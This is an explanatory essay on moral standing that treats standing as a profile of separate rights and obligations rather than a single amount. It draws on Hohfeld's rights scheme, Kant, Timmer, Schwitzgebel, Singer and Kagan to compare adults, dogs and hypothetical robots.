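# Moral standing as a set of separate rights and obligations: humans, animals and robots compared

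## Moral standing, rights and obligations: what the words mean

On the ordinary view, people can wrong a dog, but a dog cannot wrong them. Most people think it wrong to torture a dog, but few of them would blame a dog for stealing food. The owner may scold it to train it, or shut the kitchen door next time to prevent another theft. People routinely destroy a family dog that kills or injures a child, but even then the usual justification is safety rather than blame, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *good dog*. Courts once tried animals and often executed them, but hardly anyone wants to bring that practice back.

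Moral standing, which many philosophers call moral status, is the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. The term comes up when people disagree about how to treat a kind of being, as in debates over livestock, animal experiments, abortion, people with severe cognitive impairments and, more recently, robots. People in these debates often treat standing as a quantity, with adult humans at the top and everything else below. On the profile view, an entity's standing is instead a list of separate rights and obligations. An entity can have strong standing in one respect and none in another, and the list need not reduce to a single amount. Explaining either view clearly requires a few terms from moral philosophy and one piece of legal theory.

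### Mattering for one's own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status exactly when it matters morally, at least a little, for its own sake and not just because it matters to others. A painting can matter a great deal to many people, and someone who slashes it for fun may well act wrongly. But as the bioethicists David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum point out in *Moral Status*, the vandal does not wrong the painting. He wrongs the people with a legitimate claim over it, whereas someone who beats up a person wrongs the person he attacks.

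DeGrazia and Millum turn the contrast into a test with two conditions. X has moral status if and only if moral agents (beings that can have obligations) have obligations regarding their treatment of X, and have them for X's sake. They then argue that only beings with interests can meet the test, and therefore only sentient beings, those capable of experiences that feel good or bad. One can accept the test without accepting this theory about who has standing. Someone who believes that trees matter for their own sake is using the same concept but applying it more widely.

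What moral standing involves depends partly on the moral theory. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, so for them a being has standing when its pleasures and pains count toward that total. Other theorists hold that we have reasons to act for a being's sake that are prior to any such total and may conflict with it. On this view, ignoring those reasons without justification wrongs the being, and we owe it to the being not to ignore them. Utilitarians can also speak of owing and wronging, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they do not need to. The language of rights and obligations fits the other theories more naturally.

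### Obligations to a thing and obligations about it

A person can act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of a rich person who donates nothing to charity. This may be wrong, but no specific poor person can complain that the money was due to him. In contrast, someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person they made it to, because they had a duty to that person, and this normally calls for an apology or compensation.

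To describe an obligation not to damage something fully, we therefore need to know to whom people owe it. If the thing is a neighbour's car, they owe it to the neighbour. The obligation concerns the car only indirectly and does not give the car moral standing.

Immanuel Kant thought that every obligation concerning animals was indirect. In his lectures, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, he gives the example of a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. He thought the man fails in no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people as well. Later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he instead described the duty "with regard to" animals as a duty that a human being has to himself (Camenzind 2021, *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*).

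Indirect obligations can be demanding. Kant condemned cruel slaughter, working an animal beyond its capacities, and agonising experiments done merely for speculation. He also thought owners should be grateful to an old horse or dog as if it had been a member of the household. Camenzind remarks that this is more than any current welfare law requires. Animals still had no moral standing in Kant's theory, because none of these obligations were for their sake.

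Direct and indirect obligations can require the same conduct. To distinguish them, DeGrazia and Millum imagine someone beating to death a bird that has no owner, where nobody will ever find out. If the act is still wrong, they argue, the only adequate explanation is that it wrongs the bird. The case rules out explanations based on harm to an owner or offence to onlookers. It is less decisive against Kant's later position, because a duty to oneself needs no onlooker. Camenzind points out that on this position torturing an animal is impermissible even when no third party suffers.

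### Agents and patients

A moral agent is an entity that can have moral obligations and that others can hold responsible for meeting them. A moral patient is an entity to which others can owe obligations. "Patient" here has its old sense of someone who is acted upon. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says more briefly that agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters.

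An ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. She must keep her promises, and other people must not assault her. An infant is a patient but not an agent: anyone who hurts it wrongs it, but it wrongs nobody by crying at night. A dog is in the same position, except that the infant will normally grow into an agent and the dog will not. Delon (2024) writes in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that passers-by at a playground are reluctant to hold the children morally responsible, but that parents can be blameworthy for what happens to their children and their dogs.

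Müller mentions the usual assumption that every moral agent is also a moral patient.

"Agent" is a much wider term than "moral agent". Delon observes that dogs at play are agents of some sort and even follow tacit rules, but the rules are not moral ones. Some writers on "artificial moral agents" borrow a less demanding sense of "agent" from software engineering, and Müller says that questions of responsibility and rights do not arise when the word is used that way. According to Behdadi, young children, nonhuman animals and machines are typical examples of entities that philosophers say lack moral agency in the fuller sense, and a central premise of this view is that a moral agent must be a fit target for praise or blame.

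The meaning of "patient" also varies. The American philosopher Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, used the word only for beings that lack moral agency. He wrote in *Introduction to Part One* that such beings can do neither right nor wrong, although what they do may be harmful. The adult is therefore a patient in Müller's sense but not in Regan's. Regan's disagreement with Kant does not depend on how the word is used. According to Regan in the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), Kant gave the equal right to respect only to moral agents. Regan gave it to every "subject-of-a-life", meaning a being with experiences and a welfare of its own, whether or not it is an agent.

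### Four kinds of right

"Right" is an even looser word. The American legal theorist Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers and judges used it for four different relations and switched between them without noticing. Philosophers now widely accept his distinctions. The table shows his scheme, using "liberty" where he wrote "privilege".

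| Kind of right | A has it when | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | B owes it to A to do something, or to refrain from something | An employee's right to her wages |
| Liberty | A has no duty to refrain from the act | Picking up a shell on the beach |
| Power | A can change rights or duties, her own or someone else's | Inviting a neighbour in, which gives him permission to enter |
| Immunity | B cannot change A's rights or duties | A flatmate cannot give away A's bicycle, because it is not his to give |

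Claims and liberties are easy to confuse. Hohfeld illustrates the difference with the right to eat a shrimp salad. Suppose the owners of the salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not agree to keep out of his way. He has a liberty to eat it, so he violates nobody's rights if he succeeds. But he has no claim to eat it, so if one of the owners holds on to the dish and he gets nothing, nobody has violated his rights.

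Taken literally, the definition of a liberty gives the dog in the kitchen a liberty to take the food, because a being that cannot have duties has no duty to leave the food alone. By the same reasoning, a gust of wind has that liberty too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar oddity that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noticed: a city council has no power to award a citizen a pension, so the citizen has an immunity against receiving one, but it would be strange to call that immunity a right. Some of the positions in Hohfeld's scheme are rights only in a technical sense. The dog's liberty is one of these, since it means only that the dog has no duties and gives the dog no protection.

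Liberties and powers concern what their holder does, whereas claims and immunities concern what other people do. The rights that people ascribe to an infant are therefore mostly claims. An infant cannot promise, consent or waive anything, but its claim against abuse holds against everyone else, whether or not anyone has agreed to it.

### Correlativity and the two senses of "obligation"

Claims have a property that the rest of the subject leans on heavily. Each one corresponds to a duty in somebody else:

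*A has a claim against B that B do x if and only if B owes A the doing of x.*

Here x can also be an omission. If a landowner has a right that Y stay off the land, then Y has a duty to the landowner to stay off. Hohfeld called these two statements equivalent. They describe the same relation from each party's side.

"No rights without duties" is true in the sense that wherever A has a claim, some B has a duty, but it does not follow that A has any duties. An infant has claims against everybody but no duties. The idea that morality is a system of reciprocal relationships, so that only those who can give moral consideration are entitled to receive it, is a separate thesis that needs its own argument. Not every duty produces a claim, either. If a rich person's duty to give to charity is owed to no one in particular, then no one in particular has a claim to the money.

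The formula also helps with a disagreement that is partly about vocabulary. DeGrazia and Millum hold, at least as a first approximation, that sentient beings without self-awareness have moral status but no moral rights. They can still hold that people have obligations for the sake of such beings, because they reserve "right" for a protection that blocks appeals to the greater good. In Hohfeld's sense, if people owe it to a very simple animal not to hurt it for no reason, the animal has a claim, even if other considerations easily override it.

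This formula is still the standard starting point, but some philosophers object to it. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nicolas Cornell describes someone who overhears a lie, acts on it and is harmed. Cornell thinks that the liar has wronged the eavesdropper without having owed him the truth, which would mean that we can wrong people without violating a duty we owe them. Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, argues that "claim right" has several possible meanings and is ill suited to picking out one distinctive moral position.

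A phrase like "robots and obligations" is ambiguous because it could refer to how robots must behave or to how people must treat them. Obligations borne are those that the entity itself must meet, as in "a mother's obligations". Obligations owed are those that others have towards the entity, as in "obligations to animals", which are things people must do, or refrain from doing, for the animals' sake. By correlativity, the obligations owed to an entity are the same thing as its claim-rights. Listing a dog's right not to be tortured separately from people's obligation to the dog not to torture it therefore counts one thing twice.

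An entity's profile therefore lists what it owes and what others owe it, together with any liberties, powers and immunities it holds. Each right or obligation on the list is a component. An adult has both claims and obligations. On the ordinary view, an infant or a dog has claims but no obligations. It is disputed whether an entity's obligations are part of its moral standing, since the definition of standing covers only how the entity matters.

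### Moral and legal rights

Hohfeld was writing about law. Legal rights derive from the laws of a society and moral rights rest on moral reasons, so the two need not match. Some corporations are legal persons, but this does not imply that they matter for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animals are property in law, although Camenzind notes that some animal welfare legislation has declared that they are no longer things. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation, has filed a series of cases asking New York courts to recognise particular chimpanzees as legal persons. If a court refuses, the chimpanzee lacks the legal rights of a person in New York, but its keepers may still be wronging it.

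## The argument that moral standing is a profile rather than an amount

On the ordinary view an adult human has every protection that a dog has and a good deal more, so it is easy to say which of them has more standing. Comparing two beings is harder when each has something that the other lacks. The case for the profile view turns on comparisons of this kind, and it has four premises:

1. An entity's moral standing consists in specific rights and obligations.
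2. These components rest on different grounds, such as the capacity to suffer or the capacity to act on moral reasons.
3. The grounds can separate, so that an entity has a lot of one and little or none of another.
4. Nothing in the notion of moral standing fixes an exchange rate between components, that is, a rule for how much of one makes up for the lack of another.

The conclusion is that two entities can differ in standing without either having more of it. Premises 1 to 3 allow one entity to be higher on one component and the other to be higher on a different one. Premise 4 rules out settling this conflict by adding up the components and comparing totals.

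Philosophers have mostly defended these steps separately. For machines, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2021) come closest to stating the conclusion explicitly. In *How Much Moral Status Could Artificial Intelligence Ever Achieve?*, they suggest that an entity's degree of moral status can vary with the moral reason in question, the circumstances and the purpose. If so, the question of how much standing a robot has is incomplete until someone specifies with respect to what. They expect this view to resolve some, but not all, debates about AI systems.

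Others have come close to this idea. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), there is no single question of AI moral status, because AI systems differ in design and probably in their needs. Any rights would have to vary between broad categories of system, much as the law treats an adult, a foetus, a corporation, a lobster and a chimpanzee differently. This is weaker than the profile view, since one could give each category its own list of rights and still rank the lists. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) separates the question of what rights beings with feelings should have with respect to their feelings from the question of what rights purposeful agents should have with respect to their purposes. It leaves both questions to later work.

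### What belongs on the list

Premise 1 stays close to the usual definitions, which already describe standing in terms of what others owe a being for its own sake. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, quote an older definition by DeGrazia, which requires these obligations to rest at least partly on the being's interests. DeGrazia regards "moral status" as convenient shorthand for these obligations and the interests behind them. If he is right, a being's standing is nothing more than that, and the part of premise 1 about how others treat the being is close to true by definition.

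Clarke and Savulescu mention another reason for keeping the term. It helps to explain our obligations by connecting what we owe a being with its non-moral properties, such as its mental capacities. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses measles names the common cause of a fever and a rash. If standing is a single thing that explains all of a being's rights, it could still be an amount, however varied those rights are. But if the right not to be tortured and the right to run one's own life have different grounds, no single thing explains both. The objection to premise 1 is therefore only as strong as the case against premise 2.

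A profile of moral standing has to leave out some rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's status from the mere existence of rights, and gives the example of a parent who kills his own child. The child had a right against everyone not to be killed, and a further right against him because he was its parent. Only the first right is part of the child's moral status, because status covers reasons that hold regardless of special relationships and contracts. Without some such restriction, lending money would add to the lender's moral standing by giving her a right to repayment.

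### Whether the grounds can separate

Suppose for now that premise 2 is true, and that protection from suffering rests on sentience while self-government rests on the ability to deliberate and choose. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI systems that may be conscious, adopts roughly this division. In its framework, a greater capacity to suffer strengthens the obligation to prevent suffering, and greater autonomy strengthens the obligation to respect preferences.

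Dogs and infants show that sentience can exist without moral agency, but this gives the argument only limited support. If the two separated only in this way, a dog's profile would be a shorter version of an adult's. We could then rank all beings without weighing sentience against agency, because each would have everything that those below it had and something more. Profiles conflict only if there is also a being that deliberates well but has little or no capacity to suffer.

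The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* that AI could bring this about. He identifies three groups of features that people cite to explain why humans rank above dogs. Hedonic features concern the richness of pleasure and suffering, including long-term grief. Rational features include planning, resisting temptation and honouring agreements. Eudaimonic features, from the Greek word for flourishing, are capacities for activities such as friendship, art, political life and meaningful work. Humans exceed every other known animal in all three, or at least believe they do, so nobody has yet had to decide which group matters most.

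A conscious AI might have humanlike powers of reasoning but hardly any feelings. Schwitzgebel's example is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, before he receives his "emotion chip", at least on some interpretations of the character. Another AI might be capable of intense pleasure but barely capable of rational choice. Schwitzgebel's extreme example is a planet-sized machine that has the equivalent of 10<sup>30</sup> human orgasms every second and no higher thought. Theories of moral status differ on whether such a machine would be our superior, our equal, or not a person at all.

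Schwitzgebel places three kinds of AI system on a scale. "Subhuman" AI lacks something necessary for full personhood, "humanlike" AI matches us in every morally relevant respect, and "superhuman" AI matches us in every respect and vastly exceeds us in at least one. As the profile view would predict, some systems fit nowhere on this scale, and he needs a further category, "divergent" AI, for them.

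Still, he treats these cases as a reason to find out which theory of moral status is correct, and thinks even a century is an optimistic estimate for doing so. If one of the theories is correct and ranks every being, the divergent machines have a place in the ranking that we do not yet know. His cases therefore support premise 3 but do not settle premise 4.

The American political philosopher John Rawls described persons as having two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a non-sentient AI could in principle have both, and would then be a person in Rawls's political sense. Schwitzgebel assumes instead that an AI with no conscious experience would fall far short of personhood, however humanlike its behaviour.

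The argument for profiles can avoid this dispute, because a conscious robot that felt almost no pleasure or pain would separate the grounds just as well. Even if nobody could be a moral agent without some capacity for feeling, an agent could still have much less of it than a dog has. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes a controversy over whether sentience without moral agency, or moral agency without sentience, is enough for personhood. People can disagree about what follows when the two separate only if they can make sense of the separation.

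The conclusion is about what can happen, so a possible case is enough to support it. Whether it makes a practical difference depends on what exists. If the grounds of moral standing always rose and fell together, a single amount would summarize standing as well as a profile would, and the profile's extra detail would be unnecessary. Similarly, clothes can come in small, medium and large because people with long arms mostly also have long legs.

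### Weight and content

In *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, Timmer (2023) asks what it would mean for one entity to have higher moral status than another, without trying to settle which entities rank where. In his terminology, an entity with moral status has a bundle of rights and interests that we have moral reasons to protect, and it has them because of some "status property" such as sentience. This property can be complex. For example, if being cognitively sophisticated or being natural were each enough, people and rivers could both have moral status without sharing any relevant property.

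Timmer argues that status can vary along two dimensions, the weight of the reasons to protect the bundle and what the bundle contains.

Differences in weight can work in three ways:

- With lexical priority, the reasons to protect the higher entity always win.
- With weighted priority, they win if other things are equal, but not always. A minor harm to an adult may be justified if it prevents a major harm to a mouse.
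- With exclusionary priority, some reasons drop out of consideration instead of being outweighed. An appeal to the greater good might justify overriding an animal's interests but count for nothing against a person's rights.

Bundles can also differ in size (how many rights and interests they contain) and in content (which ones they contain). A larger bundle must contain something the smaller one lacks, so bundles that differ in size always differ in content. Bundles of the same size can also differ in content, and two bundles of five rights each may have no right in common. A larger bundle need not include everything in a smaller one. For example, one entity might have only right A, and another only rights B and C.

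Weight and content vary independently, and Timmer calls them "orthogonal axes". A mouse and a child may both have an interest in not being physically harmed, although the child's interest has more weight. Conversely, two entities might have different bundles that deserve equally strong protection. Timmer says that DeGrazia and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy anticipated the two dimensions. The encyclopedia illustrates variation in content with a case in which there is a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it.

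Timmer's main illustration compares a child with an adult. What he calls the moderate claim is that one of them has all the rights and interests of the other and at least one more. The radical claim is that each has at least one that the other lacks. Perhaps only children have a right to unstructured time for play and exploration, an idea he takes from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, and perhaps only adults have a right to self-determination. He offers this as an illustration and hesitates to say that it is accurate. If the radical claim is true, we can find two conflicting profiles without considering robots.

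Timmer's reply to Thomas Douglas gives a reason for doubt. Douglas had argued that two beings with the same moral status can have different rights, because a badly injured person has a stronger claim to medical help than someone with a slight injury. Timmer replies that both have the same right to adequate help, and that what counts as adequate depends on the injury and the cost. Similarly, perhaps the child and the adult both have a right to what their stage of life requires, which is time to play for the child and control over her own affairs for the adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers some support for this view. It says that the right kind of aid depends on a being's stage of development, and that full moral status concerns how strong the reason to aid is. It also notes that people usually grant a seven-year-old full moral status while allowing adults to overrule some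 of her choices for her own good.

Redescribing rights this way creates a problem for anyone who thinks that standing is an amount. Taken far enough, it gives the adult, the child and the dog the same single right to whatever suits a being of their kind. This removes the conflict between their lists of rights, but also anything in the lists that puts the adult above the dog, so any ranking would have to come entirely from differences in weight.

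Timmer also denies that a larger bundle must mean higher status, though he finds it plausible that the two tend to go together. A being with a short list of entitlements that includes a nearly absolute right not to be killed could deserve far more protection than one with a long list of minor entitlements.

Weight and content also don't have to change at the same points. Timmer divides the degrees to which an entity can have a status property into ranges. In a scalar range, more of the property brings higher status, while in a non-scalar range all entities have equal status even if they have different amounts of the property. Rivers might all have equal status, however natural each one is, and rank below humans. An account might add new rights at one threshold and change the priority rules at two others. *When Should We Protect AI?* has a mixed design in which stronger evidence about an AI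 system triggers new types of obligation at certain thresholds, and between thresholds the degree of uncertainty adjusts how much the system's welfare counts. The paper also mentions David Wendler's objection that no properties enhance moral status. It avoids the objection by tying its levels to specific obligations rather than to general moral importance.

Much of Timmer's discussion gives a whole bundle one weight, but he also allows single rights to have their own priority. Someone might accept a minor harm to a person to prevent major damage to a river, yet hold that the person's right not to be killed always overrides the river's interests. If each right has its own weight, the entity as a whole need not have one. Its standing is then a profile, meaning a list of components, each with its own stringency. Timmer himself does not conclude that standing is a profile. His framework is meant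 to describe any account of degrees of standing, including one with a single smooth scale.

### Three invented profiles

A small example illustrates what premise 4 rules out. In it, three components each get a score from 0 (none) to 3 (as much as an adult human has). The hypothetical robot can act on moral reasons fairly well and make some decisions about its own affairs, but it cannot suffer. The last two columns give weighted sums of the scores.

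| | Protection from suffering | Obligations borne | Self-government | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total, weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Robot | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The adult scores higher than both the dog and the robot on every component. One entity *dominates* another when it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. The adult therefore ranks first whatever positive weights we give the components.

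Neither the dog nor the robot dominates the other, so which has more standing depends on the weights. When protection from suffering gets most of the weight, the dog's total is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the robot's is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The second set of weights reverses their order. If protection from suffering has weight *w* and the other two components share the rest equally, the dog's total is 2*w* and the robot's is 1.5(1 − *w*). These are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. The dog has more standing when *w* is above that value, and the robot has more when it is below.

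Anyone who thinks a being's own obligations are no part of its moral standing can leave that column out. Timmer invites readers to add duties to the bundle or omit them. Omitting them changes the numbers, but the conflict remains. The dog then has (2, 0) and the robot (0, 1), and the dog is ahead if protection from suffering gets more than a third of the weight.

The fact that neither dominates also does not make the dog and the robot equal in standing. Suppose engineers raise the robot's score for self-government from 1 to 2. If the two had been exactly equal before, the robot should now be ahead. But it still scores lower than the dog on protection from suffering and higher on the other components, so neither dominates, just as before the improvement.

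The scores represent levels of protection or responsibility, not probabilities, although proposals about AI sometimes use fractions as probabilities. Schwitzgebel considers "credence-weighted" rights for a machine that has, say, a 15 per cent chance of being a person. It might get 15 per cent of a vote, and rescuers might save five humans over six such machines, but not over a hundred. He points out that the fraction reflects doubt about whether the machine deserves equal treatment, not knowledge that it deserves less. The full title of his essay *Debatable AI Persons* lists "patchy rights" as a separate option. As the name suggests, a patchy scheme would grant some rights and withhold others, whereas credence-weighting reduces every right by the same factor.

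### Where an exchange rate could come from

A decathlon has a single winner because its rules include scoring tables that convert times and distances in ten events into points. The ordinary notion of athletic ability includes no such tables, so someone who knows what "athletic" means may still be unable to say whether a sprinter is more athletic than a shot-putter. According to premise 4, "moral standing" is like "athletic" in this respect.

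It is hard to deny that the notion of moral standing includes no rule for combining its components. DeGrazia's definition, for instance, mentions obligations and interests but gives no rule for adding them up. But it doesn't follow that neither the dog nor the robot has more standing, because a moral theory might provide a rule, just as the decathlon's rules settle who wins even though they are not part of the notion of athletic ability. A utilitarian, for example, could convert every component into welfare and count self-government only so far as it makes a life go better. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no correct moral theory provides such a rule, which is a claim about morality that the meaning of the word "standing" cannot establish.

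Forced choices are a poor way to find a rate for weighing the components of moral standing against each other. If a dog and a robot are in a burning building and there is time to save only one, the rescuer has to choose even if their profiles conflict. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against inferring moral status from the strength of a reason to help. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both think that death is much worse for an ordinary adult than for most animals, so there is a stronger reason to save the adult, even if their moral status is the same. A rescue also tests only one component, the claim to be saved. Whether the robot may refuse an order and whether we should hold it responsible for an accident are separate questions, and there is no reason to expect all the answers to favour the same entity.

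Everyday judgements give premise 4 a little support. Clarke and Savulescu compare moral status with the British peerage, where an earl ranks above a viscount and a viscount above a baron, but moral status as people usually attribute it forms only a partial hierarchy. Most people put humans above other animals, but there is no widely accepted order among the other animals. The lack of an exchange rate would explain this, but so would ignorance about what it is like to be a crab or a crow. In that case, there could be a complete order that nobody has worked out.

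Even without an exact exchange rate, rough agreement on the weights can be enough to settle a comparison. Suppose everyone agreed only that protection from suffering should get more than half of the total weight. The dog's total would then be above 1 and the robot's below 1 on every permitted set of weights, so the dog would have more standing. Defenders of the profile view therefore need reasonable weights to fall on both sides of the break-even point for at least some pairs of entities. This is plausible for the dog and the robot, because the theories Schwitzgebel describes differ so widely. It is much less plausible for a dog and a machine whose only component of moral standing is a trivial degree of self-government.

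### Incomplete rankings and cycles

Timmer draws a slightly different conclusion from such conflicts. Suppose one entity has the larger bundle, but there is a weightier reason to protect another entity's bundle. Each then has higher status in one sense. Timmer infers that we may be unable to give a transitive ranking, in which A is above C whenever A is above B and B is above C. According to Timmer, any account that requires such a ranking must show that these cases are impossible or never occur in practice.

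Timmer's example shows that a ranking may be incomplete, which is a different problem from a failure of transitivity. A man can be taller but lighter than his brother. The brothers can still be ranked by height and by weight, but there is no answer yet to which is bigger. A failure of transitivity requires a stronger assumption, such as a rule that an entity has higher status overall if it is ahead in *either* sense. By that rule, each of Timmer's two entities ranks above the other.

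Dominance cannot produce such a circle. If A is at least as high as B on every component, and B is at least as high as C on every component, then A is at least as high as C on every component. Dominance does leave some pairs unranked, such as the dog and the robot. Weighted totals cannot produce a circle either, because they are numbers, and numbers have a fixed order.

To get a cycle one has to add a rule that can produce one. A natural candidate is majority rule, on which an entity has more standing than another if it is higher on most of the components. Consider three entities with these scores:

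| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A scores higher than B on components 1 and 2, B scores higher than C on components 1 and 3, and C scores higher than A on components 2 and 3. Under the majority rule, each entity therefore has more standing than one of the others and less than the remaining one. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of components. Equal weights would give all three entities a total of 6, so the cycle comes from the majority rule and not from the profiles. The rule does not always produce a cycle. In the earlier example, it ranks the adult first, the robot second and the dog third.

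Priority rules can cause a similar problem. Rainer Ebert objects to lexical priority because a tiny difference in a status property cannot explain a huge difference in protection. Timmer answers that one can limit lexical priority to entities that differ widely in that property. Imagine humans in a top range, dogs in a middle range and mice in a bottom range, with lexical priority only for humans over mice and weighted priority between neighbouring ranges. Suppose that sparing a mouse a painful death outweighs sparing a dog a moment's discomfort, and that sparing the dog outweighs sparing a human an even slighter irritation. By lexical priority, sparing the human that irritation outweighs sparing the mouse a painful death, so the three rankings form a cycle. Rejecting either judgement about the dog would break the cycle, but weighted priority was supposed to leave room for such judgements.

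## The case for a single status, and the case for dropping the notion

Two views avoid incomplete or circular rankings of moral standing by leaving nothing to rank. Many writers on animal ethics hold that every being with moral standing has the same standing, and that people differ morally from dogs only in what they stand to gain or lose. Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, is the best-known defender of this view. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls it unitarianism because it allows only one kind of moral status. He rejects it and argues that status comes in degrees. Other philosophers would drop the notion of moral status and talk only about obligations.

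### Equal weight for equal interests

Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests implies that a pain of a given intensity and duration is equally bad whether a human or an animal feels it. But he also thinks that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse, because people anticipate, remember and understand more of what is happening to them. Schukraft (2020), in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, quotes both remarks to show that a unitarian can often put the human first without giving human pain extra weight, because the human has more at stake.

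DeGrazia and Millum state the principle more exactly. Equal consideration means giving equal moral weight to comparable interests, those where roughly the same thing is at stake for each individual. They distinguish unequal interests from unequal consideration, so we can treat humans and cats differently without discounting the cat's interests. Confining a healthy adult human to one house harms her more than it harms a cat, because she has plans and relationships that take her elsewhere. Death usually harms her more too. We should provide formal education to humans but not to cats, and we may make decisions for a cat's own good that we could not make for an adult human.

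By the same reasoning, a dog has no right to vote because voting would do nothing for it. But its interests still count. When a town council decides whether to allow fireworks, the dog's terror matters as much as the same terror in a voter.

We have to hold the stakes fixed to tell equal consideration from unequal consideration. Suppose that a person would lose 50 units of welfare by dying and a cat would lose 5. With equal consideration, saving the person is ten times as important as saving the cat. If the cat's interests get only half weight, it is twenty times as important. Saving the person matters more on both views, so we cannot use this case to show which is right. But if the person and the cat have equally severe headaches, the headaches matter equally under equal consideration, while the cat's matters half as much if its interests get half weight.

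DeGrazia and Millum think that anyone who gives the cat's headache less weight has to name a relevant difference. A person's life story and long-term projects explain why she loses more by dying, but it is hard to see why they should make her headache worse than an equal one in a cat. They also argue that the main forms of unequal consideration are unstable. If greater psychological complexity makes a monkey's interests count for more than a turtle's, it should also make some people's interests count for more than other people's. One could avoid this by having only two levels, one for persons and one for everything else, but then one has to explain why complexity matters between mice and people but not between mice and dogs.

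DeGrazia and Millum raise a further problem with the case of a man they call Fred, whose severe cognitive disability permanently prevents him from becoming a person in their sense. If cats' interests count for less because cats are not persons, then so do Fred's. They give little weight to most people's belief that animals matter less than humans, because those people benefit from it.

DeGrazia and Millum do not think equal consideration is enough on its own. They imagine a house with two children and an infestation of rodents that probably carry disease and that no non-lethal method has removed. They think killing the rodents is permissible, which would be hard to justify if rodents had a right not to be sacrificed for the benefit of others. But they want people to have such a right. In their example, a country conscripts Abe, a retired rower and new father, for its Olympic team. This wrecks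 the family life he had planned, and the wider benefits do not make it acceptable. DeGrazia and Millum therefore add full rights for persons, and weaker rights for beings such as dogs that have some awareness of themselves over time. Overriding a weaker right is easier to justify.

### How much of this is about words

DeGrazia and Millum say that whether their account implies differences in moral status depends on what the phrase means. The account doesn't give less weight to some beings' comparable interests, but it does give some beings rights that others lack, so it implies differences in status if having those rights counts as having a higher status. Two people could therefore agree about everything we owe to a crab and to a person, and still disagree about whether the two have the same status.

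Part of the dispute with the profile view is over the word "status". A unitarian may use it for what makes a being's interests count at all, while a defender of the profile view may use it for the resulting entitlements. Someone who accepts equal consideration will still list different obligations to a cat and to an adult human. These lists are profiles, even though a single principle generates both. Delon thinks that Singer has a hierarchical theory "for all intents and purposes", because creatures with more at stake give us stronger reasons to protect them.

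Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone defined "status" the same way. DeGrazia and Millum think that only sentient beings have interests, so a robot that pursued goals without feeling anything would have no claims. On the profile view, it could have a claim to make some of its own decisions, if the claim to self-government rests on something other than sentience. The two views could therefore disagree about whether people wrong such a robot by overruling it.

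Another question is whether all interests fit on one scale. A utilitarian who converts everything into welfare has such a scale, but she would use it to compare what is at stake in a particular choice, such as which of two beings to rescue, and this comparison does not give either one more standing. Equal consideration also does not require converting everything into welfare. Kagan points out that a unitarian can be a deontologist, someone who thinks it can be wrong to harm the innocent even when the results would be better overall. Such a unitarian could believe that animals and people have the same basic rights without believing that those rights can be summed into a total.

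The principle of equal consideration also covers only how others should treat a being. A unitarian can agree that an adult has obligations and a dog has none, but the principle does not explain why.

### Status as a multiplier

Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) is the fullest recent defence of hierarchy. He uses "standing" for counting morally at all and "status" for how much one counts, whereas most writers treat the words as synonyms. He argues that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more, unless there is some special reason why they don't. Since people have more of them than other animals do, and some animals have more than others, he concludes that people have a higher status than animals and that some animals have a higher status than others.

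Sebo (2019), in *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*, a review of the book, describes how status enters the calculation. One formula that Kagan considers multiplies a being's welfare by its status:

*moral value = amount of welfare × status*

If a person has status 1 and a mouse has status 0.1, a gain of 5 units is worth 5 when it goes to the person and 0.5 when it goes to the mouse. For a unitarian, both gains are worth 5.

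Kagan also argues against unitarianism from the fair distribution of welfare. In Schukraft's illustration, a mouse has a welfare of 9 out of a possible 10, and a human has 10 out of a possible 100. Many people think that we should reduce inequalities in welfare, or that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. If either principle applies to humans and mice alike, we should help the mouse first, although its life is going almost as well as it can and the human's is going badly. Kagan cannot take seriously the idea that we have a pressing duty to correct this inequality. A unitarian could accept the result or give up these principles, but Kagan finds both options implausible.

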